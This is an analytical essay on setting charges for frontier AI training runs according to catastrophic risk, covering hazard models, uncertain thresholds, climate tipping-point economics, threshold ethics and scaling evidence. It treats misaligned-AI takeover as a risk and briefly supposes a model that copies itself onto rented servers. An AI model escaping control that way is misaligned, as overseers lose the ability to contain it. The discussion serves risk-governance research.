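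A frontier training run looks more like the counterexample. It advances AI capability without giving safety researchers, regulators or the people who secure data centres more time to work. In Gan's scenario, too, safety knowledge grows with calendar time, at a fixed share of the lab's compute, however fast the frontier moves. Stronger models would narrow the gap if they made safety research much more productive, and Gan runs a version in which they do. But a charge on a run has to reflect what that run speeds up, and an argument about accelerating all technology at once doesn't settle what the charge should be.

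For step hazard, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of speed on the total danger from a given amount of progress depends on an exponent, ζ. Leaving policy aside, suppose the danger per month is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. If ζ = 1, as in Gan's formula, speed makes no difference to the total. Faster progress lowers the total if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. With ζ = 2, for example, doubling the speed quadruples the danger per month but halves the number of months, so the total doubles. ζ would exceed 1 if, say, a lab that made several advances at once could not examine any of them properly. No one seems to have measured ζ for AI.

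Their case for faster progress is stronger when governments respond well. Richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, so faster growth leads them to do so sooner. Under the best possible policy, faster progress can lower cumulative hazard even when ζ is somewhat above 1. Among other caveats, they note that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse this result, and that none of it is an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies.

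A revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Some readers have claimed more than the mathematics supports. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, says that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But it also reproduces a passage from the revised paper stating that faster growth makes the transition riskier if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

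Whether speed helps therefore depends mainly on what safety research accomplishes in the meantime. Gan examines the extreme case in which it accomplishes nothing. In that case, holding capability research to 7.7 percent of the lab's compute stretches the 18 months to 30 and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. Even so, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab then crosses the dangerous levels faster. The same pause raises the risk if it starts at month 12.8 or later.

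The other condition concerns the danger after capability reaches 1. Gan's main scenario counts none, on the reasoning that an AI that capable, if still under control, could help align its successors. Finishing sooner therefore ends the danger sooner. Gan also defines a version in which the final model stays as dangerous as it was on arrival and only further safety research reduces the danger. In that version, the two terms of m·A − w are equal at the moment of arrival, and at every earlier date the lost research outweighs the time saved, so going faster no longer reduces total risk. The negative number in the table's last row thus depends on an assumption about what happens after the period in the model, and a regulator who granted a discount to late, fast runs would be relying on that assumption.

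### The same danger in three units

In this scenario, the size of the error from a flat charge depends a great deal on which unit is charged. The figures below, calculated from Gan's parameters, describe the full-speed path and include the protection from safety knowledge.

The average hazard is 1.386 / 18 = 0.077 per month, which is about 16 times the starting rate of 0.0047 and about a sixteenth of the final rate of 1.20.

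Per unit of capability, the hazard is 0.381 × 9^F. It rises ninefold, from 0.38 to 3.43, around an average of 1.39.

Hazard per month is hazard per unit of capability multiplied by the speed of progress. By the end, a given amount of compute yields capability ten times as fast. Compute also grows eightfold, but this multiplies speed by only the square root of 8, or 2.83, because Gan assumes diminishing returns. Speed therefore rises about 28.3-fold, and multiplying this by the ninefold rise in hazard per unit of capability gives the 255-fold rise in hazard per month.

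For compute, let one unit be the work that all the lab's chips could do in one month at the start. Capability research uses half the chips, so it consumes compute at a rate of 0.5 units a month at first and 4 units a month by the end. The total is

0.5 × (8 − 1) × 6 / ln 2 = 30.3 units,

and the average hazard per unit is 1.386 / 30.3 = 0.046. At the start the hazard per unit is 0.0047 / 0.5 = 0.0094, about a fifth of the average. At the end it is 1.20 / 4 = 0.30, which is 6.5 times the average.

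| Unit | Start | Average | End | End divided by start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 0.0047 | 0.077 | 1.20 | 255 |
| Unit of capability | 0.38 | 1.39 | 3.43 | 9 |
| Unit of research compute | 0.0094 | 0.046 | 0.30 | 32 |

A flat charge on research compute, set at the average, would be too high until about month 15.6 and too low after that, when about 70 percent of the cumulative hazard accrues. Charging for the lab's total compute would give the same ratios because the research share is constant.

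For a large enough run, the error is smaller than at the extremes. A run that took the frontier from 0.5 to 1 would use about a third of the research compute and carry three quarters of the hazard, so its hazard per unit of compute would be 2.3 times the overall average. The factor of 6.5 applies only to the last small addition.

The low ratio for capability doesn't make it the best thing to charge for, because stretching the upper part of the index could make risk rise even more gently along it without changing the actual danger. An inspector can at least count units of compute, but the regulator would still need to know where on the path a lab was.

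### How much of the steepness is assumed

All of these inputs are, in effect, assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent are the AI Futures Project's judgments. The group gives no figure for how the danger is distributed and says only that the early stages "might incur less risk" than the later ones. Gan added the three-quarters share. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper that uses the same hazard model, lists both that share and the even split between state and step hazard as assumed inputs.

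If hazard per unit of capability grows exponentially and three quarters of the total hazard lies in the upper half of the index, then hazard per unit of capability triples over each half and rises ninefold overall. If the upper half held 90 percent, hazard per unit of capability would rise 81-fold, and hazard per unit of research compute would rise 286-fold instead of 32-fold. With an even split, hazard per unit of capability would be flat, but hazard per unit of research compute would still rise 3.5-fold because progress speeds up more than compute grows.

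Gan also fits the model to a climb of 36 months, longer than the medians of 9 to 18 months in the AI Futures Project's published forecasts, though the 90th percentiles of those forecasts range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Over this longer climb, hazard per month rises about 720-fold, but hazard per unit of research compute rises only 11-fold because compute grows 64-fold. A regulator who knew exactly how dangerous each level of capability was could therefore still set the wrong charge per unit of compute by misjudging how fast the field was moving.

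Many people would put the overall probability lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety Forecasting, which in 2022 gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates are for somewhat different questions from the AI Futures Project's example, which concerns one 18-month stretch at full speed. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range.

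Substituting a lower probability multiplies every hazard in the scenario by the same factor, so all the ratios stay the same. Gan's separate results on how strict a limit on danger can be are also unchanged. If safety research is as productive as before, haste still begins to lower the risk at month 15.9. The risk attributed to a run does fall. The last column of the table gives the probability added by the run from 0.5 to 0.6, used for three months.

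| Full-speed probability | Cumulative hazard | Hazard per month, start to end | Added by the run, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.386 | 0.0047 to 1.20 | 14 |
| 25% | 0.288 | 0.0010 to 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.0004 to 0.091 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.0002 to 0.044 | 0.65 |

Lowering the overall probability from 75 percent to 5 percent divides it by 15, but divides the cumulative hazard by 27 and the run's contribution by about 22. Two regulators who disagree about the overall probability therefore can't settle on a charge by scaling it in proportion to that probability, and have to convert their probabilities to hazards first.

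## When nobody knows where the threshold is

Two regulators can agree on the overall probability of a catastrophe and still want very different charges, because they expect the danger at different levels of compute or capability. Suppose both believe in the sharpest possible threshold, where training below it is perfectly safe and the run that crosses it causes a catastrophe at once. A regulator who knew where the threshold was could simply charge the whole loss, L, to the run that crossed it and nothing to runs that stopped short.

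In practice a regulator has only a spread of guesses about the location. Statisticians call such a spread a prior when it describes what someone believes before the evidence comes in. Let C now mark how far the frontier has advanced, in units of the compute it took to get there, so that a later run repeating an old result does not add to it. A catastrophe has happened by C if the threshold lies at or below C, and not otherwise, so

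P(C) = probability that the threshold lies at or below C.

The danger jumps at the threshold, but P rises smoothly if guesses about where the threshold lies cover a wide range. The S-curve example could describe this situation. Someone who is very unsure where the threshold is, but thinks it equally likely to lie below or above 100 units, would get a similar curve. A gentle slope in P may therefore mean that the danger builds gradually, or only that the regulator knows little about where the threshold is.

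### Two ways of not knowing

Suppose the threshold lies somewhere between 1 and 32 units, with an "even prior" that makes it equally likely to fall in any of the 31 units in between. At the start, each unit has a 1/31 chance, or 3.2 percent, of containing the threshold. The forward average is therefore L/31, which is exactly the right charge per unit.

Under a "doubling prior", the threshold is equally likely to fall in each of the five doublings from 1 to 32, so each carries a 20 percent risk, spread evenly within the doubling. The first doubling, from 1 to 2, is one unit wide and the last, from 16 to 32, is sixteen units wide, so the risk per unit is 20 percent in the first and 1.25 percent in the last. The forward average is still 3.2 percent per unit, which understates the risk of the first unit by a factor of about six and overstates the risk of each of the last sixteen by a factor of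 2.6.

Either prior could represent ignorance about the threshold, but they can't both be neutral. The even prior suits someone who has no idea which unit contains the threshold, and the doubling prior suits someone who doesn't know its order of magnitude. The even prior puts 52 percent of the danger in the last doubling because most of the units are there. If capability rises by a fixed step each time compute doubles, a regulator who thinks every step of capability is equally risky is using the doubling prior for compute, perhaps without noticing.

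### Survival changes the price

All these figures are estimates made when the frontier stood at 1. Suppose it reaches 16 units without a catastrophe. Under the doubling prior, four of the five doublings are now ruled out, so the threshold must lie in the last one. That 100 percent probability is spread over 16 units, which gives 6.25 percent per unit, five times the regulator's initial estimate for those units.

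The even prior gives the same answer. Sixteen equally likely units remain, so each has a 1/16 chance of containing the threshold. Two regulators whose estimates for the first unit differed sixfold now agree on all the remaining units.

In general, for a run that takes the frontier from C to C + R with no crossing so far,

chance of crossing = [P(C + R) − P(C)] / [1 − P(C)].

The table applies this to runs that each double the compute behind the frontier.

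| Run | Doubling prior, seen from the start | Doubling prior, given no crossing yet | Even prior, seen from the start | Even prior, given no crossing yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 20% | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 to 4 | 20% | 25% | 6% | 7% |
| 4 to 8 | 20% | 33% | 13% | 14% |
| 8 to 16 | 20% | 50% | 26% | 33% |
| 16 to 32 | 20% | 100% | 52% | 100% |

Under the doubling prior, a regulator who set prices at the start and never revised them would charge 0.20 of L for the run from 16 to 32, a fifth of the right amount. The figure of 6.25 percent per unit also goes out of date during the last doubling. If the threshold has still not been crossed at 24 units, the next unit has a 12.5 percent chance of crossing it.

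This looks perverse because people usually take a clean record as a good sign. It looks that way partly because the example assumes that a threshold certainly exists below 32 units. Suppose instead that there is a 50 percent chance of no threshold in the range, and a 10 percent chance that it lies in any given doubling. On reaching 16 units safely, the regulator has ruled out 40 percent of the possibilities. The last doubling accounts for 10 of the remaining 60 percentage points, so the chance of crossing the threshold there is 10/60, or about 17 percent. The total danger still ahead has dropped from 50 percent to 17 percent, which is reassuring, but the charge for the last doubling has risen from 0.10 of L to 0.17 of L. This always happens with a fixed prior, because ruling out some possibilities makes each remaining one more likely.

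The crossing risk of the next run also depends on whether an earlier crossing would be visible. Under the doubling prior with a certain threshold, there was an 80 percent chance of having crossed by 16 units. If only half of all crossings would have become visible by now, and none has been seen, the regulator compares 40 percent (crossed, not yet visible) with 20 percent (not crossed). The chance that the frontier is already past the threshold is then two in three, and the chance that the next doubling crosses it is one in three, down from 100 percent if every crossing would be visible. The right charge for the next run's crossing risk falls by two thirds even though the situation is much worse, since stopping the run would not undo a crossing that has already happened.

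### Tipping points in environmental economics

Economists studied this kind of problem for pollution long before anyone proposed pricing training runs. *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976) defined a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that cuts society's consumption to zero, and distinguished temporary catastrophes from irreversible ones. Radioactive pollution from a nuclear plant counts as temporary, while accidentally using up a resource that has no substitute is irreversible, which for a planner amounts to losing the rest of the future. L has so far meant something like the irreversible kind. Part of the loss from a temporary catastrophe depends on what people do afterwards.

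In *Accounting for global warming risks* (1996), Tsur and Zemel studied the case where the uncertainty comes from not knowing which pollution level triggers the event, rather than from chance in the process itself. They found that the best policy is then to hold pollution steady at any level within an interval, rather than only at a single level.

The reason is that raising pollution above its previous maximum risks crossing the threshold, while lowering it gives up production without reducing that risk. Lowering it offers no protection because the present level has already proved safe, assuming that a crossing would show at once. Over some range, neither change is worth making. For AI, the same asymmetry puts a kink in the charge at the frontier, because the crossing risk is zero for any run that stays behind the frontier and jumps to a positive amount per unit just beyond it.

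The first developer to train to a given level can face the same probability of catastrophe whether the risk comes from ignorance or from chance, but the difference matters a great deal for later developers. Suppose a first run carried a 2 percent risk and ended safely, and ten other developers then train to the same level. If the 2 percent reflected ignorance about where a fixed threshold lies, the ten runs carry no risk of crossing it, because the first run showed that the threshold is higher. If every run has its own independent 2 percent chance of going wrong, the ten together carry a risk of about 18 percent. A regulator has to decide which of these the estimate describes before charging anyone but the first developer.

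Climate economists have included an unknown threshold when calculating a carbon tax. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a climate system that shifts abruptly and irreversibly once warming passes an unknown temperature. The policymaker learns about the threshold by observing how the system responds in each period. Every temperature not yet reached, up to some limit, is equally likely to be the trigger, so this is the even prior applied to temperature instead of compute.

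Lemoine and Traeger split the effect on the tax into two parts. The first accounts for the risk that an extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes a crossing. The tonne warms the planet slightly, which makes a crossing slightly more likely, so the tax should include that added probability multiplied by the resulting loss of welfare. The second accounts for the harm the tonne does after a crossing, whichever tonne caused it. Carbon dioxide emitted today will still be in the air then, and may do more harm than it would have done before the crossing.

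In their simulations, the possibility of tipping raises the optimal tax more as time passes, and the resulting policy lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. The even prior would suggest roughly this pattern, since each degree of warming that passes without tipping concentrates the remaining risk in fewer degrees, though other factors in a climate model also push the tax up.

Undark (2016) reported on a model with several tipping points that put the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more ton, at $116 on average, compared with the official US figure of $36 at the time. The two numbers come from different models, so tipping does not explain the whole gap. *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz and colleagues, 2021) puts the chance that tipping points more than double the social cost of carbon at about 10 percent, and warns that most of its numbers are probably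 too low.

An extra factor of two or three would be a modest correction compared with the AI examples so far. But a carbon tax starts with the ordinary damage from steady warming, and tipping points add to that. A charge for catastrophic risk alone has no such base, so an error about the threshold affects the whole price.

### When crossing is not the end

Crossing the threshold might cause a lasting increase in the hazard rate rather than an immediate catastrophe. For example, a model that can copy itself onto rented servers might do no harm for a year, and might never do any if somebody found a way to contain it.

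Suppose a run has a 5 percent chance of crossing the threshold. If crossing means immediate catastrophe, the run adds 0.05L to expected loss. If crossing instead adds 0.02 a month to the hazard rate until researchers find a remedy, the expected loss depends on how long they take. If they take six months, the extra cumulative hazard is 0.12, which gives an 11 percent probability of catastrophe after a crossing, and the run adds about 0.006L. If they take two years, the cumulative hazard is 0.48, the probability is 38 percent, and the run adds about 0.019L. If they never find a remedy, the expected loss approaches 0.05L. These calculations leave out other sources of catastrophe. Immediate catastrophe is thus the limiting case in which nobody can respond, and a regulator who assumes it will overcharge if responses are quick.

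The harm from living beyond a threshold, which Lemoine and Traeger describe, also has an AI counterpart, at least in principle. A developer might publish a model that is harmless now, and somebody might later discover a technique that makes all such models dangerous. The published copies would then add to the harm, even though publishing them did not contribute to the discovery. A charge based only on the chance of crossing the threshold would leave out this added harm.

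A run inside explored territory can add state hazard without any crossing risk. Suppose the frontier stands at 16, a second company trains a model to 8, and a fixed threshold would have shown itself by now. The run cannot cross that threshold, but it can still add state hazard because another model at that level is now in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* similarly concludes that a pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. If a crossing has already raised the hazard, halting the frontier will not lower it.

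It is hard to know what has already been explored. Counting operations won't settle it, and a single capability score probably won't either. A model that matches the frontier overall may be the first to reach a given level in virology, in which case it is exploring in that field.

### Chickens, T-shirts and the average

Philosophers have spent decades on a version of this question, asking whether the expected harm of one more act equals the average harm per act when harm comes only at thresholds. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that it does, using the example of a shopper deciding whether to buy a chicken. Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the buyer enjoys. But if chickens come in crates of 25, the butcher might order another crate only after 25 have sold, so most purchases change nothing.

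One purchase in 25, however, triggers an order for 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many have sold has a 1/25 chance of causing the suffering of 25 chickens, so the expected effect is the suffering of one chicken, the same as the average. The order size doesn't change this result, because if the butcher reorders after every T sales, the chance is 1/T and the consequence is T birds.

Kagan then corrects a flaw in this version. If 67 people buy a chicken on a given day, the butcher orders two crates, and would have ordered two without any one of them. Even the fiftieth buyer, whose purchase triggered the second order, made no difference, because the next customer would have triggered it instead. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. Without special information, the chance of that is again 1 in 25, and the expected effect is again one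 chicken.

If n people act and only one of the acts triggers a harm B, each person has a 1/n chance of being responsible, so the expected harm of each act is B/n. At the start, the even prior fits this case exactly, with 31 units in place of n people.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies with the example of a man who prints T-shirts in his basement. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month and always prints 20,000, selling the surplus to a neighbour who burns them in a stove. He would print 25,000 the next month only if sales passed 18,000. Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts, so the expected effect of one purchase would be one shirt only if its chance of crossing the threshold were 1 in 5,000. Given his sales record, the chance is far smaller, and the expected effect is essentially zero.

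Budolfson concludes that the chance of triggering an effect depends less on how many people are acting than on how far the present position is from the tipping point. Someone who knew only the average effect might reasonably assume that their own act had that effect, but people usually know more. Budolfson thinks they know more about real food supply chains, where unsold meat and other slack absorb small changes in demand.

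Kagan had already allowed an exception of this kind. A shopper who learned for certain that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, with orders triggered at multiples of 25, would know that a 67th purchase would do no harm. The two sides therefore agree that evidence can show a purchase to be harmless, but disagree about how often anyone has such evidence.

Later work mostly agrees with Kagan about chickens, but on narrower grounds. In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden accepts the T-shirt case but says that slack in a supply chain moves the thresholds without removing them, and that even industry experts could not say where they are. Hedden notes that more evidence about where the thresholds are usually lowers the expected effect of an act, but raises it for someone right at a threshold.

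Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, start from an empirical estimate that a million extra purchases lead to about 760,000 extra chickens. The effects of successive purchases must add up to that total, so they can't all be tiny. The paper gives two arguments for applying this to a single purchase. The first assumes that a typical purchase is not vastly less effective than the others would be, a premise they call Parity. The second assumes only that the shopper is unsure about total consumption. If the shopper's uncertainty about annual US sales has a standard deviation of 10 million chickens around 9.6 billion, one purchase adds at least 0.68 of a chicken in expectation, however unevenly producers respond. This argument doesn't apply to the T-shirt buyer, because the range of likely sales is narrow compared with the distance to the threshold.

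For a training run under the even prior, Kagan's equality holds at the start, when the next unit and the average unit each carry a risk of 1/31. At 16 units, it holds only if the regulator averages over the sixteen unexplored units. By then, the original average of 1/31 is about half the correct figure.

The doubling prior violates Parity even before any evidence arrives. It gives the first unit a 20 percent chance of crossing the threshold, which is sixteen times the last unit's chance and well above the average of 3.2 percent. The 31 chances still add up to 100 percent, as Isaacs and colleagues' reasoning requires, but that total fixes only their average. Parity is needed to make each chance close to that average.

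Uncertainty about the threshold doesn't justify using the average either. A shopper has no idea where they stand in the queue, and there is always another crate, so being far from one threshold means being nearer the next. But the catastrophe in these examples has only one threshold, and a developer about to train the most capable model yet knows roughly where the frontier is. A unit picked at random from the whole range carries a 3.2 percent risk under either prior, but frontier runs don't happen at random points in the range.

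Budolfson's point about distance is therefore the stronger one for AI, and it means that the true risk can be either below or above the average. Like the T-shirt buyer, the follower who trains to 8 while the frontier is at 16 has no true crossing risk, although the average is 3.2 percent. If the frontier is at 16 and tests show that the threshold lies between 20 and 24, but not where in that range, a run from 16 to 18 also carries no crossing risk. A developer who then trains from 20 to 21 is the person Hedden describes, right at the threshold, and that single unit carries a 25 percent risk, almost eight times the average.

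Tests like these would not change what the regulator expects to charge for a given run. At 16 units, before any test, the next unit carries a 6.25 percent crossing risk under both priors. If a test could reveal which four-unit stretch holds the threshold, there would be a three-in-four chance that this unit carried no crossing risk and a one-in-four chance that it carried 25 percent, which again averages 6.25 percent. The test would, however, change which runs go ahead. A run worth 0.10 of L to its developer would proceed at the untested charge of 0.0625 of L, but with the test it would proceed only if it was found to carry no crossing risk.

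## How steeply risk rises: the evidence

No one has a test that can find a catastrophe threshold, and no AI catastrophe on the scale at issue has happened, so there is no record of past disasters to fit a curve to. A regulator has to assemble the slope of P from two quantities that researchers can study separately: how much capability one more unit of compute buys, and how much risk one more unit of capability adds. With F for capability, as before,

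P′(C) = dF/dC × dP/dF.

Suppose ten more units of compute raise a capability score by 2 points, and each point adds 0.01 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. The ten units then add 0.02 percentage points, or 0.002 per unit. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for those 2 points, the risk per unit of compute would double, although the resulting model would be no more dangerous.

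There is good evidence on how compute affects capability, though AI companies released much of it only in November and December 2026. The evidence on how capability affects risk is mostly expert opinion.

### Measuring capability by prediction

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text before developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for things like working code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a sample, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have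 a loss of zero. Pretraining loss is also called "log-perplexity".

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models on its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and argued that companies should use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The recent GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of OpenAI's and Anthropic's data. These losses mean that the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37 percent with GPT-3.5 to 47 percent with Astra. This rise of only 10 percentage points separates an early chatbot from models that produce groundbreaking mathematics.

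Most of the fall in loss came late. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. A further drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old pace and less than eight months at the new one. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would have suggested that the fall would slow.

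The new pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing for two years to scale up its pretraining. The break coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI also had spare compute to use up, and the pace should slow once it has.

Anthropic's losses weaken that explanation a little, because they also began falling faster in 2026. They dropped by 0.034 in the 23 months from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 0.025 in the seven months from Mythos Preview to an internal model from November. That is about 2.4 times as fast, though the last model is unreleased, which flatters the recent pace. (Anthropic's figures are on a different scale from OpenAI's, so only the trends are comparable.)

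Part of OpenAI's break could also be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of unseen code is small. A change in how the models divide text into tokens may have affected the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### Measuring capability by test scores

Loss leaves out whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI, measures the finished model by combining its results on many benchmarks. The method is item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

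score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a·(F − d))),

where F is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. With a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent, and a model two units above it scores 88 percent. A computer searches for the values of F, d and a that best fit all the known results together, so a model needs to have taken only some of the tests.

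Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to technical notes titled *Epoch AI*, AECI scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. The difference can be small. OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on AECI and 147 on Epoch's version, where the 90 percent range is 145 to 149.

Anthropic presented the two kinds of measurement side by side in Kaplan's December post. The figures below, as 机器之心 reports them, combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's scores.

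| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, yet their scores are 22 points apart. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. Of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, GPT-4.5 has the lowest text-prediction loss but scores below both o1 and o3, so a charge based on loss would have been highest for a model far from the strongest. Three successive Claude Sonnet models from Anthropic also had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

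Even when both measures change, the ratio between the changes varies. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.2 to the internal model of November, loss fell by 0.012 and the score rose by 6.9 points. The score rose about four times as much per unit of loss reduction in the earlier step.

The indices also did not jump when OpenAI's loss did. METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text they write while working through a problem. Two models with equal loss could then differ widely in what they achieve when given time to reason. METR describes the note containing this hypothesis as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) covers the hypothesis in Swedish.

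An index reflects whatever its benchmarks test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as earlier kinds of model. All three measures lean toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, which allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data on earlier models.

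The industry-wide trend also hides differences between companies. In a later comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Because each company sped up once, a regulator who mistook Anthropic's change for a second acceleration of the whole field would expect too much capability from the next run.

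Loss is the easier of the two measures to manipulate. Kaplan argues that a developer could make it look worse by changing how the training run winds down, without harming the final model. Customers don't pay for low loss, whereas a company would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the tests to do badly on a capability index.

### What an operation buys

For the regulator, dF/dC is the unstable quantity. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. That explains how most of the Claude models released in 2026 could stay under 10²⁶ operations, counting reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also made a stronger claim in the post, that a developer that put no limit on its pace of research might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run.

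Such a developer still needs compute for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning, so the final run may be a small part of the compute needed to reach a new level of capability. If so, dividing the new capability by the compute of that run gives a much higher return than dividing it by all the compute the laboratory used.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), on which Epoch based its index, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach now would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

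Efficiency also varies between developers at any one time. Magic, a small AI company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about one fiftieth of the operations, for roughly $500,000. Under a charge per operation, DeepSeek would pay about fifty times as much as Magic for a base model of about the same quality.

The return on compute also depends on whether it is spent on training or on answering questions. In the charts that OpenAI published with o1, a hundredfold increase in the compute spent on answering raised the score on AIME, a school mathematics competition, from about 20 percent to about 80 percent. The line for reinforcement-learning compute was about half as steep. If both lines continued, the same gain would require about a ten-thousandfold increase in training compute. A charge on training would not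 apply to the compute used for answering.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, written before the 2026 loss data, gives an earlier example of a weak link between scale and capability. It says that GPT-4.5 scaled pretraining up by another factor of ten and was then "quietly retired", while developers turned to reinforcement learning for their gains. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that laws built around pretraining scale would weaken if pretraining stalled. Pretraining has since sped up, so that premise looks weaker, but the warning still holds because better algorithms weaken those laws just as a change of method would.

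### A fixed price per operation

Suppose a regulator charges $1 billion for a run of 10²⁶ operations, or $10 per 10¹⁸ operations. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could reach the same capability for a charge of $167 million after one year and $28 million after two. To keep the charge for that capability at $1 billion, the regulator would have to raise the rate by about 16 percent every month.

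Cheaper imitation may not matter much, since a follower can add little risk of crossing a threshold. The more serious error concerns the leader. A developer who uses 10²⁶ operations next year gets what would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ this year and still pays $1 billion. In the S-curve example, a sixfold gain lowers the midpoint from 100 units to about 17. Going from 10 to 20 units then adds 0.46 to the probability of catastrophe instead of 0.0069, about 66 times as much for the same money.

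The regulator could raise the rate in line with average algorithmic progress, but each developer has its own algorithms and usually keeps them secret. According to IT之家, Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but can't be sure because it doesn't see their data.

Legal thresholds defined in operations go out of date for the same reason. 机器之心 notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. If progress is sixfold a year, that tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of it.

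### Expert estimates of risk

A charge needs the probability of catastrophe at one level of capability and at the next. Few studies have asked for anything like that.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) comes close to measuring how steeply risk rises with capability. It surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records, asking them for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. The increase of 1.2 percentage points applies to each year the capability is available, so it is a state hazard rather than a one-off risk from a training run.

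Most of the experts expected models to reach that level only after 2030. Tests alongside the survey indicated that o3 had reached it by April 2025. Misjudging the timing doesn't refute the 1.5 percent estimate, but it does suggest that the experts didn't understand well the systems whose effects they were estimating.

The experts' two medians don't establish how much risk each point on a capability index adds. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index. If GPT-4o stood for the baseline and o3 for the dangerous capability, each index point would add an average of about 0.055 percentage points of annual risk. However, the experts answered a question about virology, and other subjects dominate the index. The medians also don't show where between the two levels the risk rises. The full increase of 1.2 percentage points might come at the last step, when a novice no longer needs an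 expert's help, or most of it might come much earlier.

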